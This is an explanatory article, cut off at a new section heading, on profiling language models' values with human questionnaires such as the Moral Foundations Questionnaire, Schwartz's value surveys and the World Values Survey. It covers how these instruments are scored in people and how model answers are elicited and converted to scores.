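# Profiling the Values of Language Models with Human Questionnaires

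## Describing a model's values instead of grading them

Value profiling is a way of studying language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give a model a questionnaire that psychologists or survey organisations wrote for people, then work out which human population gives the most similar answers. The result is a value profile, which has one score for each value or moral concern on the questionnaire. A study might report that a model scores high on care and low on obedience, and that its answers are closer to Sweden's than to Egypt's. Researchers can report this without deciding whether the Swedish answers are right.

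The alternative is to grade a model's values with an exam. Researchers write moral questions, assign each a correct answer, and report the percentage the model gets right. But people disagree about which answers are correct.

The ETHICS dataset shows how much work it takes to build a stable answer key for moral questions. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality, using English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. They discarded scenarios on which the annotators disagreed and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For longer stories from the forum site Reddit, they kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. Even after this filtering, annotators in India matched the commonsense key 93.9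 per cent of the time, which the team took as a sign of some cultural disagreement about the right answers. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model knows the moral basics, but the key is stable because it leaves out the questions on which populations divide.

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that scoring answers as right or wrong assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Philosophers contest both assumptions. Rival moral theories also give different verdicts on the same case. A utilitarian, who counts consequences, would push one man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, but a Kantian, who forbids using a person merely as a means, would not. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that an ethics benchmark is impossible. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*,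 Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) make the milder complaint that plural moral frameworks and pervasive biases make an answer key hard to build. The milder complaint is enough to motivate profiling, because an answer key for the footbridge case has to favor one moral theory over another, whatever one thinks about moral facts.

### One item, scored twice

An invented questionnaire item reads, "A grown-up daughter should turn down a good job abroad if her parents want her to stay near them." Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Suppose a model answers 2.

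The model gets a point if the author of the answer key thinks that adults should choose their own careers, and no point if the author thinks that children owe their ageing parents company. Suppose that a survey organisation has put the same statement to two groups. Group A's answers average 1.8 and group B's average 4.1. The model's answer of 2.0 is 0.2 away from group A's average and 2.1 away from group B's, so a researcher can report that the model is closer to group A. Both authors can accept that report even if they still disagree about the daughter.

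Marking the answer against a key is normative scoring because it applies a standard of what is right, while reporting the distance to each group is descriptive profiling. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) formalize this contrast in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI. The descriptive task is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that a population π gives on a moral question q. The normative task is to use a moral theory T to produce a judgement, with a justification that follows validly from T's principles. A model can do either task and fail at the other. For example, it might reproduce group B's answers about the daughter perfectly but be unable to derive any of them from any theory of filial duty.

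Some existing tests combine description and grading. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) separates benchmarks based on prescriptive theories, such as utilitarianism, from those based on descriptive frameworks or crowds of human judges. ETHICS draws its topics from prescriptive theories but uses crowd judgments as its answer key. A model's ETHICS score therefore also measures agreement with a population, but the test treats that population's judgments as the correct answers.

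In this example, the sentence about the daughter is an item, a single question or statement in a questionnaire. The construct is the attribute the item is meant to measure, here something like deference to parents. A real questionnaire would use several items for it, because answers to any one item also reflect other things, such as attitudes to emigration in this case. Groups A and B are reference groups, the human samples the researcher compares the model with.

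A measurement is reliable if it is consistent. It is unreliable if the model answers 2 today and 5 tomorrow, or 2 to one wording and 5 to a paraphrase. Validity is whether a score means what the researcher takes it to mean. A model that answers 2 to every item is perfectly reliable, but its 2 on an item about parents carries no information about its view of parents. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) therefore treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

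### What the researcher is measuring

A language model is a large neural network that calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is after a given stretch of text. It writes by adding one fragment after another. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on models, explains that the software can either always take the most probable fragment or draw one at random according to the probabilities. If it draws at random, the same question may get different answers on different runs.

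Training has two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of books and websites. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses human feedback and smaller collections of example answers to turn the base model into an assistant.

Post-training also changes the stances a model expresses on moral and political questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two public collections of example answers and checked their stances during training. One collection, WildChat, contains real conversations with a chatbot. Training the small model Llama-3-3B on it raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca,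 a synthetic set of everyday tasks, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a stance in favour of immigration by 0.15.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100 per cent. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group's answers more strongly than the training data did. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. A value profile therefore describes one trained version of a model answering in one particular way, rather than a whole model family such as Llama.

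### The five steps of a profiling study

Nearly every study of this kind follows the same five steps, and each step requires a decision that the questionnaire's human respondents never had to think about. Nguyen and Ahmad's study, which placed language models on a well-known map of the world's cultures, is a convenient example.

1. Choose a questionnaire. Nguyen and Ahmad used ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The questions cover matters such as the importance of God, national pride and whether abortion is ever justifiable. The decision here is which values to look for, since a concern that no item touches cannot appear in the profile.

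2. Obtain answers. The researcher decides how to word the instructions, whether the model may reason first, how often to repeat each question and what to do about refusals. Nguyen and Ahmad told each of twelve models that it was a human being, asked for a bare answer without reasons, and ran every question under thirty versions of the instruction in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion every time, so it has no place on their map.

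3. Compute scores. Someone has to decide how to turn a pile of answers into a few numbers. Nguyen and Ahmad reduced each set of ten answers to two coordinates by principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which the countries differ most. The horizontal axis runs from survival values (security, conformity) to self-expression values (tolerance, autonomy), and the vertical axis from traditional to secular. They then averaged the coordinates within each tone. One can also keep the whole spread of answers, on the ground that an average hides minority positions.

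4. Choose a human sample. The decision is whose answers will stand for humanity or for some part of it. Nguyen and Ahmad kept the 88 countries with complete data on all ten questions; Tao and colleagues, whose design they followed, had 107. Other studies compare models with political parties, religious groups or age groups.

5. Calculate resemblance. The researcher picks a measure of closeness. On a map this is distance, and the countries nearest to the model's point are the ones it resembles most. Under the neutral tone every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the self-expression half.

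These decisions can change the finding. A change of tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.41 units on the map, roughly the distance between actual countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that, on the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries, similarity to human answers depended significantly on whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step, and on whether the software took the most probable answer or drew one at random. The broad tilt towards self-expression looks robust, but findings about which country a model most resembles are much less reliable.

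### Answers, values and what the values ought to be

People tend to confuse three claims when they interpret a study's result, though each needs different evidence: that the model gave these answers, that it has these values, and that it should have other values.

A report of a model's answers holds for the conditions under which the model gave them. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, Johnson (2026) describes asking LaMDA, an early Google model, how important family was in its life. One reply called family the most important thing. When Johnson asked how important or not important family was, LaMDA put friends ahead of family. Both replies are accurate data about LaMDA, but neither is strong evidence of what it values.

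Saying that a model has values implies that something stable lies behind its answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a model's values as a latent and stable structure of preferences. They looked for this structure by putting 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Most of the models were further from their closest human country than any two countries are from each other, and many varied less in their answers than any national population does. The researchers conclude that the models have value systems of their own.

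The answers show a stable pattern, but it may not reflect values, because a fixed habit of choosing the agreeable end of a scale would also produce tight clusters far from every country. Part of the argument for a stable core comes from a task in which models pick an emoji to go with a tweet. Two models often repeated the same wrong choice in that task, and it is hard to see what moral preference that could reveal.

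Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it. Similarly, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, but that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that these are beliefs. Values can be treated the same way, so that "the model has these values" means that its questionnaire answers predict what it does elsewhere. Researchers can test this without settling what goes on inside the model.

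Survey data alone cannot show that a model should have different values, because that claim also needs a moral premise. LaCroix and Luccioni make this point about the Moral Machine, an online game that collected people's choices about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. The data describe what people said they would choose, so concluding from them alone that the car ought to do the same derives an "ought" from an "is".

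*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) concedes that human opinion is the best target available if there are no moral facts, but objects that researchers usually present their sociological facts as if they were facts of ethics.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to slide from describing a model's values to grading them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a descriptive question, whether a model's answers have the same distribution as those of a human population, but its title already calls the gap misalignment and offers to mitigate it. Liu and colleagues are more open about the premise. They call a model with no systematic preference for either group desirable, because favouring one group may leave the other's opinions poorly represented. That is an argument about fairness, and one can disagree with it, for example by questioning whether a model should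 split the difference on every question that divides two groups. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), which presents a method for bringing a model's choices closer to a country's, warns that "Alignment is not legitimacy." The method makes a model better at reporting what a population said, but a decision to act on the report needs separate moral review.

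### Johnson's case for description

Johnson gives the clearest statement of what profiling could achieve if researchers kept these claims apart. Johnson argues that most benchmarks for language models are normative even when they look neutral, because they test conformity to standards that developers chose, often Western and English-speaking ones. A descriptive benchmark shows where a model's answers fall among recorded human answers, with no pass or fail. Johnson calls this "measurement before prescription". At Google in 2022 and 2023, Johnson built such a benchmark from World Values Survey questions. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers with the distribution of human answers in each country.

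The philosophical basis for describing a model's values is value pluralism, the view that there are many legitimate values, that they can conflict, and that no common scale settles the conflicts. Johnson rejects both the idea that one set of values binds every society and the relativist idea that all values are equally valid in their own context. If pluralism is true, a benchmark cannot resolve a conflict such as that between loyalty to parents and personal freedom. It can show where a model stands on the conflict and leave the decision about changing the model to democratic debate among people from many disciplines. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, defend the same approach after finding that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could overwrite the values in a text along predictable cultural lines. They argue that a descriptive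 method shows whose values dominate and when. LaCroix and Luccioni had earlier made a similar recommendation for a different reason. They proposed talking about values rather than ethics because doing so requires people to specify whose values they mean.

Kierans and colleagues point out that a high score for care shows only that a model treats harm as morally important. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both get that score and still disagree about what to do. So a profile of a model's values does not guarantee that the model will act well, and Johnson does not claim that it does.

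A harder question is whether the method avoids relying on a moral standard. Johnson accepts that every claim about a measurement's validity is also a claim about what matters. Someone chose the people to compare the model with, and a report that it differs greatly from them can be read as a moral judgment. Whoever wrote the questionnaire also had an idea of what counts as a moral concern. A moral standard may therefore enter through the reference group or the questionnaire items, even though researchers chose not to put one in an answer key.

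## The questionnaires and how they are scored in people

Most profiling studies take their questions from one of three sources. Moral foundations questionnaires cover what people judge to be right and wrong. Questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory of basic values cover the goals people pursue in life. Cross-national surveys such as the World Values Survey cover religion, family, politics and much else, and aren't based on a single theory. Each source has rules for turning human answers into scores, and a model's profile is hard to interpret without knowing those rules.

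### Moral foundations theory and the MFQ

In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that cultures build their different moralities on a few shared intuitions, which they called foundations. The original five are care (dislike of suffering), fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority (respect for legitimate superiors and traditions) and purity (avoidance of bodily and spiritual contamination). Brahmins in one Indian study thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke rules of purity. Most Westerners see nothing wrong with either act. According to the theory, people everywhere can feel that something is impure, but cultures differ in the rules they build on that feeling.

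*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) gives five criteria for a moral foundation: people commonly use it to judge others, they react automatically and emotionally to violations, many cultures share it, people show signs of being born prepared for it, and an evolutionary explanation for it already exists. The theory's founders never insisted on exactly five foundations. They group care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together.

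The first questionnaire for the theory, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was cruel" are to their moral judgments, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second half, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", again from 0 to 5. The six answers for each foundation add up to a score between 0 and 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Liberals score a little higher on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives generally show the opposite pattern.

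Researchers often report the average answer instead of the total, and they don't all number the answers the same way. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used a Polish version that numbered them from 1 to 6. The moderate American's total care score of 20.2 is an average of 3.37 on the original scale and 4.37 on the Polish one. Anyone comparing a model with published human averages needs to check the numbering first, because a mismatch adds or removes one point.

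The human data have limits too. Graham and colleagues published the main validation study in 2011, using volunteers who had found the website YourMorals.org and wanted to explore their own morals. About 80 per cent were from the United States, 87 per cent were white, and their average education was beyond a college degree. The questionnaire's internal consistency, meaning how closely answers to items on the same foundation correlate, is also weak for some foundations. Psychologists usually want a coefficient of at least 0.70, but the Polish study found 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness.

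### The MFQ-2

Critics also complained that the theory did not properly account for equality. Someone who wants everyone to have the same income and someone who wants hard workers to earn more can both call their view fair. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). People's scores on the two were only weakly related. The average correlation across 19 countries was 0.21 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

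The MFQ-2 has 36 items, six for each of six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well), and the score for each foundation is the average of its six answers. For example, "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" counts towards the authority score. The team dropped the relevance ratings because they had lowered internal consistency and confused some researchers.

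Atari and colleagues wrote 116 candidate statements and cut them to 50 after testing them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the remaining statements to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, using local languages and samples balanced by age, gender and political views, and kept 36. These samples are much better reference groups than the original website volunteers, who were overwhelmingly WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). But each country's sample had only about 205 people, recruited from online panels. With typical variation between respondents, a country's average care score has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. The averages for Argentina (3.84), Colombia (3.83) and Belgium (3.91) are therefore too close to rank, and too close to tell which of the three a model most resembles on care.

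Internal consistency is better than in the MFQ, averaging between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the foundation. Some items still fit poorly. For example, the statement that the human body is like a temple is meant to measure purity, but answers to it were more closely related to answers to the authority items. Purity was also the only foundation to fail the team's test of whether scores can be compared across countries.

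### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

Both questionnaires mostly measure agreement with general principles, and people don't always apply their principles. Someone might call loyalty very important and then not mind when a coach celebrates with the opposing team. *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015) uses short scenes to measure judgments of particular acts. Every scene starts with "You see", has 14–17 words and shows someone breaking a norm. In one, a girl defies her father by taking the car after her curfew. Respondents rate how morally wrong the act is, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

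The team recruited people aged 18 to 40 from a national online panel, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. About 30 people rated each scene and picked the main reason it was wrong. The team kept a scene if at least 60 per cent picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20 per cent picked any other single foundation. For the girl with the car, 81 per cent picked authority. This left 132 scenes, including 16 that were odd but harmless, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a stirring spoon. After 510 more people rated all 132, the team recommended a set of 90 scenes whose ratings grouped as intended.

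The set covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (another name for purity) and a proposed sixth foundation, liberty, which is about coercion. A simple way to score a foundation is to average the wrongness ratings for its scenes, although Clifford and colleagues used a statistical technique that weights some scenes more than others.

The same label can cover different content in different questionnaires. The fairness scenes are about cheating and free riding, because the team left out race, gender and structural inequality as too political. The MFQ's fairness items include one on whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. In the same group of respondents, conservatism had a correlation of −0.25 with scores on MFQ fairness but only −0.01 with scores on the fairness scenes. A model could therefore look liberal on fairness in one questionnaire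 and neutral in the other without being inconsistent. Several of the loyalty scenes are about disloyalty to the United States, such as a former general refusing to buy American products, so they are a poor test of loyalty for an Egyptian, or for a model told to answer as one.

### Schwartz's values

Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives across many situations. Not all of them are moral. His theory has ten:

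- universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) and benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to)
- conformity, tradition and security
- power and achievement
- hedonism, stimulation and self-direction

The values form a circle in this order, with self-direction next to universalism. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Seeking power over others, for instance, often gets in the way of treating them as equals. Universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence) are opposite power and achievement (self-enhancement), and self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) are opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

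If the circle is correct, people who rate one value highly should also tend to rate its neighbours highly, and this tendency should weaken with distance around the circle. Researchers can test for the same pattern in a model's answers.

In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower values. They split self-direction into thought and action, power into dominance and resources, security into personal and societal, conformity into rules and interpersonal, and benevolence into caring and dependability. They split universalism into three values, concern, nature and tolerance. They also added face (protecting one's public image) and humility, and did not divide the other four values.

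The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values indirectly. Respondents read a short description of a person, for example someone who thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how much that person is like them. The answers run from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz designed the portraits to be more concrete than the items in his earlier survey, in which people rated abstract values directly.

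The 40-item PVQ has three to six portraits for each of the ten values, and a value's raw score is the average rating of its portraits. Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a version for clinicians, reproduces the scoring key, which assigns items 12, 18, 27 and 33 to benevolence. The 57-item PVQ-RR has three portraits for each of the 19 values. Its manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), also explains how to combine the items into the earlier ten values or the broader groups. Psychologists have since tested the PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* collects the authorized translations and scoring instructions for both questionnaires.

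A 21-item version has the best national samples, because the European Social Survey has given it to random samples of residents in European countries every two years since 2002. Schwartz described his recommended method for the survey in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*. *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes* (2025) describes a new version with 20 shorter items and gender-neutral wording, so future human data will come from slightly different questions.

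### Centring

Some people mark almost everything "like me" and others are sparing. Schwartz therefore recommends subtracting each respondent's average answer, taken over all the items, from that respondent's score on each value:

centred score = value score − the respondent's average over all items

Suppose that Ana's answers average 5.0, with 5.6 for benevolence and 4.2 for power. Ben's average 4.0, with 4.6 for benevolence and 3.2 for power. Ana's raw scores are one point higher on both values. After centring, which subtracts each person's average from their scores, Ana and Ben have the same profile on these two values, with +0.6 for benevolence and −0.8 for power.

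Centring removes an error if Ana simply marks every portrait one step higher than Ben does, but it removes a real difference if she cares more than he does about both other people and power. The centred scores can't show which happened. Centring also makes the scores depend on one another, because if one value is above a person's average, others must be below it.

Schwartz justifies centring by arguing that values guide behaviour through trade-offs. A worker deciding whether to help a struggling colleague or finish a project that might win a promotion has to put benevolence or achievement first, so the choice depends on how important each value is relative to the others. The portraits also cover the whole circle, including goals that conflict, so someone who rates all of them highly may just tend to give high ratings. The argument is good but not conclusive, since some researchers have found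 that a person's average rating can itself be meaningful. The PVQ-RR manual prescribes centred scores for some analyses, such as comparing group averages, but raw scores for others, such as factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer similarly.

Researchers usually leave MFQ scores raw. Moral foundations theory doesn't place the foundations in opposition, so a person can care intensely about all of them, or not much about any. Its best-known finding, that conservatives score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, is also about the level of each concern. The drawback is that raw scores mix moral concern with habits of using the scale. The averages that Atari and colleagues report for Egypt and Japan show how much this can matter:

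| Foundation | Egypt, raw | Japan, raw | Egypt, centred | Japan, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.38 | 3.03 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Equality | 3.56 | 2.27 | −0.62 | −0.46 |
| Proportionality | 4.37 | 3.14 | +0.19 | +0.41 |
| Loyalty | 4.42 | 2.66 | +0.24 | −0.07 |
| Authority | 4.18 | 2.67 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Purity | 4.19 | 2.63 | +0.01 | −0.10 |

Egyptians' raw scores are higher than Japanese respondents' on every moral foundation, by at least 1.2 points on a five-point scale. After centring, Japan scores higher on care, equality and proportionality, and Egypt scores higher on the binding foundations. The gap in raw scores may arise because Japanese respondents avoid strong answers or because they are less inclined to treat these matters as moral ones. Either way, centring can change which of the two countries a model appears to resemble.

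### Reverse-keyed items

Another protection against answering habits is the reverse-keyed item, on which agreement indicates less of what the scale measures. A loyalty scale might include "People owe nothing to their country", and the scorer would reverse the score for that item before averaging. Someone who agrees with everything then gets a middling score instead of a high one.

The MFQ, MFQ-2, 40-item PVQ, PVQ-RR and vignettes have no reverse-keyed items. Some MFQ items describe bad behaviour, such as cruelty, but rating cruelty as relevant still raises the care score. A respondent who answers 5 to everything on the MFQ therefore gets the maximum of 30 on all five foundations. If three of the six items for each foundation were reversed, the same respondent would get 15 on each. In the European Social Survey's values data, 1 means "very much like me", so the analyst has to reverse the whole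 scale. Reversing every item does not offset a habit of agreeing.

The MFQ has two unscored items that catch careless respondents. One is whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong, and the other is "It is better to do good than to do bad." Someone who answers 5 throughout fails the maths item, and someone who answers 0 throughout fails the other. Clifford and colleagues excluded 94 of their 510 MFQ respondents for failing at least one of these checks. Political ideology and party preference correlated at 0.62 among people who passed but only 0.21 among people who failed, which suggests that the checks work. The harmless scenes in the vignettes can also reveal careless answers, because someone who condemns drinking coffee with a spoon is probably condemning everything. Researchers who give a model only the scored items lose both safeguards.

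### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has run in waves every few years since. Interviewers question national samples of adults, usually at least 1,000 per country. The most recent completed wave covered more than 60 countries and had nearly 300 questions. One question asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Other questions have two, three or four possible answers. The survey has no overall scoring key, and many researchers compare the answers one question at a time.

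The best-known summary is the map on which Nguyen and Ahmad placed their models. Its name, the Inglehart-Welzel map, comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Of its ten measures, five mainly determine a country's position between traditional and secular values:

- the importance of God
- whether abortion is justifiable
- national pride
- whether more respect for authority would be a good thing
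- whether children should learn independence and determination rather than obedience and religious faith

The other five mainly determine its position between survival and self-expression values:

- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether most people can be trusted
- how happy the respondent is
- whether the respondent has signed a petition or would do so
- whether the respondent would put free speech and political participation ahead of order and stable prices

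To calculate the coordinates, researchers first put all ten measures on a common scale by subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. Principal component analysis then produces two sets of ten weights, one for each axis. Multiplying a person's ten standardised answers by one set of weights and adding the results gives that person's position on that axis:

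coordinate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

Here each z is a standardised answer and each w is its weight. A country's point is the average of its respondents' coordinates, after a final rescaling of the axes.

The weights can be positive or negative, so it doesn't matter that the original questions run in different directions. A respondent who always chose the option numbered 1 would be very happy and trusting, which counts towards self-expression, but would also say that homosexuality is never justifiable, which counts towards survival. Such a habit therefore affects positions on the map less than it affects MFQ scores. But reducing ten answers to two numbers loses a lot of information, so countries that are close on the map may still disagree on any given question. For example, a happy, trusting country that disapproves of homosexuality can have the same horizontal position as an unhappy, distrustful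 one that accepts it.

### Pew's surveys and Hofstede's dimensions

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has surveyed public opinion around the world since 2002. Its questions are more topical than those of the World Values Survey and cover subjects such as foreign leaders, the economy and democracy. Pew doesn't combine them into a standard set of values, so researchers who use them compare a model's answers with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer.

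Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, took the opposite approach and summarised whole countries with a few numbers. He started from surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s and found four dimensions: power distance (acceptance of inequality in power), individualism, masculinity (competition over cooperation) and uncertainty avoidance. Later work added long-term orientation and indulgence. The current questionnaire has 24 scored items, four for each dimension, and the scores come from differences between average answers. Power distance, for example, is

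35(m₇ − m₂) + 25(m₂₀ − m₂₃) + a constant,

where m₇ is a group's average answer to item 7, and so on. If everyone in the group answers one point higher on every item, the differences stay the same, so the formula has the same protection as centring. Hofstede meant the scores to describe national groups, not individuals. One run of a model gives only one set of answers, and researchers who want to use the formula as he intended must decide what would count as a group of respondents.

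## How a model is made to answer a questionnaire

A language model answers a questionnaire by continuing text, not by ticking boxes as a person does. A researcher therefore has to write a prompt that leads to a usable answer and then turn that answer into a number.

### From prompt to score

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 vignettes, including the one about the girl who takes the car after her curfew. The prompt included the usual scale of wrongness from 0 to 4 and an instruction to reply with a number. Kirgis sent each vignette as a separate request so that a model's answer to one couldn't influence its answer to the next.

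The simplest way to get a score is to read the number the model writes. Some companies also reveal the probabilities behind the answer, which carry more information. Suppose a model starts its reply to the curfew scene with these (invented) probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

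These add up to 0.80. The other 0.20 is spread thinly over words that could open a sentence, such as "This" or "Taking". The researcher ignores those words and divides each probability in the table by 0.80, so that the five add up to 1. The expected score is the sum of each answer multiplied by its rescaled probability:

expected score = 0(0.025) + 1(0.225) + 2(0.625) + 3(0.100) + 4(0.025) = 1.875

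Averaging the expected scores for all the authority scenes gives the model's authority score.

Companies often reveal probabilities for only the few most likely fragments. Kirgis used the top three, and the published formula doesn't rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. In the example it would give 1(0.18) + 2(0.50) + 3(0.08) = 1.42, because the formula treats any missing probability as belonging to the answer 0, "not at all wrong". The error is small if the top three numbers hold nearly all the probability. Most of the 21 models came with no probabilities, so Kirgis averaged ten separate replies from each.

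Another option is a majority vote. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, put each MFQ item to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 50 times and kept the most common answer, reasoning that human respondents cannot choose a fractional score such as 3.4. The choice of method matters when a model's answers are split. If a model has a 45 per cent chance of answering 0 and a 55 per cent chance of answering 4, the vote gives 4 and the expected score is 2.2, but the split is not visible in either number.

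These early models needed an example of the answer format, so the prompt included the statement "The sky is blue" with a rating, which the team varied at random. The software always took the most probable continuation, yet one version of GPT-3 gave answers to the first ten items with standard deviations between 0.45 and 1.17 on the six-point scale. Most of that variation probably came from the changes in the example's rating.

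### Answers that don't fit the form

Researchers began reading probabilities because older models followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret, according to *Look at the Text* (2024). For modern assistants, the method can give the wrong answer. The same paper shows a Llama 2 model whose most probable first fragment pointed to one option while its written reply chose another, and *My Answer is C* (2024) reports the same kind of mismatch on Pew survey questions. One cause is that a reply may open with a phrase such as "My answer is". *Survey Response Generation* (2025) suggests supplying that phrase in advance and reading the probabilities after it.

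Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, ran into most of these problems with six small and medium-sized models. They first searched each reply for a digit, but one Norwegian model wrote prose and the smallest model mostly repeated the same digit. They then read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6. One model almost always favoured 1 until they ended the prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:". When they presented the whole questionnaire at once, as a person would see it, only Google's Gemma 4 gave usable answers with the scale running in either direction. It answered 27 of the 32 items usably one way and 19 the other.

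Researchers can also let the tested model write freely and have another model classify the reply, or ask the tested model to state a percentage for every option. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports all these methods. Free writing allows answers such as "it depends", but someone then has to decide what number to assign them.

Refusals leave non-random gaps in the data. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages. GPT-5.4 gave usable answers at least 96.7 per cent of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 79 to 86 per cent, depending on the prompt. Gemini's refusals were concentrated in Arabic, so its Arabic profile disproportionately reflects the questions it answered.

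### Three different questions

A researcher interested in Egypt can put the same survey item to a model in three ways. They can give the item alone (the default question), add an instruction such as "Answer as if you are from Egypt" (a persona prompt), or ask how someone from Egypt would answer (an estimation prompt).

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the three country prompts on the four models, using people in 13 combinations of language and country as reference groups. They measured the gap between a model's answers and each group's on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's default answers in English had an average gap of about 0.34. Persona prompts reduced it by 0.031, estimation prompts by 0.073, and telling the model the user's country (e.g. "I am from Egypt") by 0.007. Estimation prompts also brought Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3 closest to the human answers, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 each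 of the three prompts reduced the gap by about 0.02.

Only a model's default answers support a claim about its own value profile. An accurate estimate of Egyptian opinion shows knowledge of Egypt, which a model can have without sharing Egyptians' views. A persona prompt tests whether the model can apply such knowledge while playing a role. A model that fails may lack the knowledge or play the role badly, and neither tells us much about its default values.

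The line between default and persona is unclear in practice. Nguyen and Ahmad told their models to answer as human beings, which is already a minimal persona. Some models may have no meaningful default. Andersen and Dichas used the MFQ's two unscored items to check whether models were responding to the items' content. Qwen3-8B had a 99 per cent chance of passing with the usual scale but only about 30 per cent when the scale was reversed so that 1 meant the high end. When told that it was an ordinary Norwegian in a survey panel, it had a 98 per cent chance of passing even with the reversed scale, so the persona helped to produce the coherent respondent that the questionnaire was supposed to measure.

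### Three studies of fragile answers

Between 2023 and 2025, three studies showed how easily a model's answers could change. The models they tested are now old, but the methods they criticised are still common.

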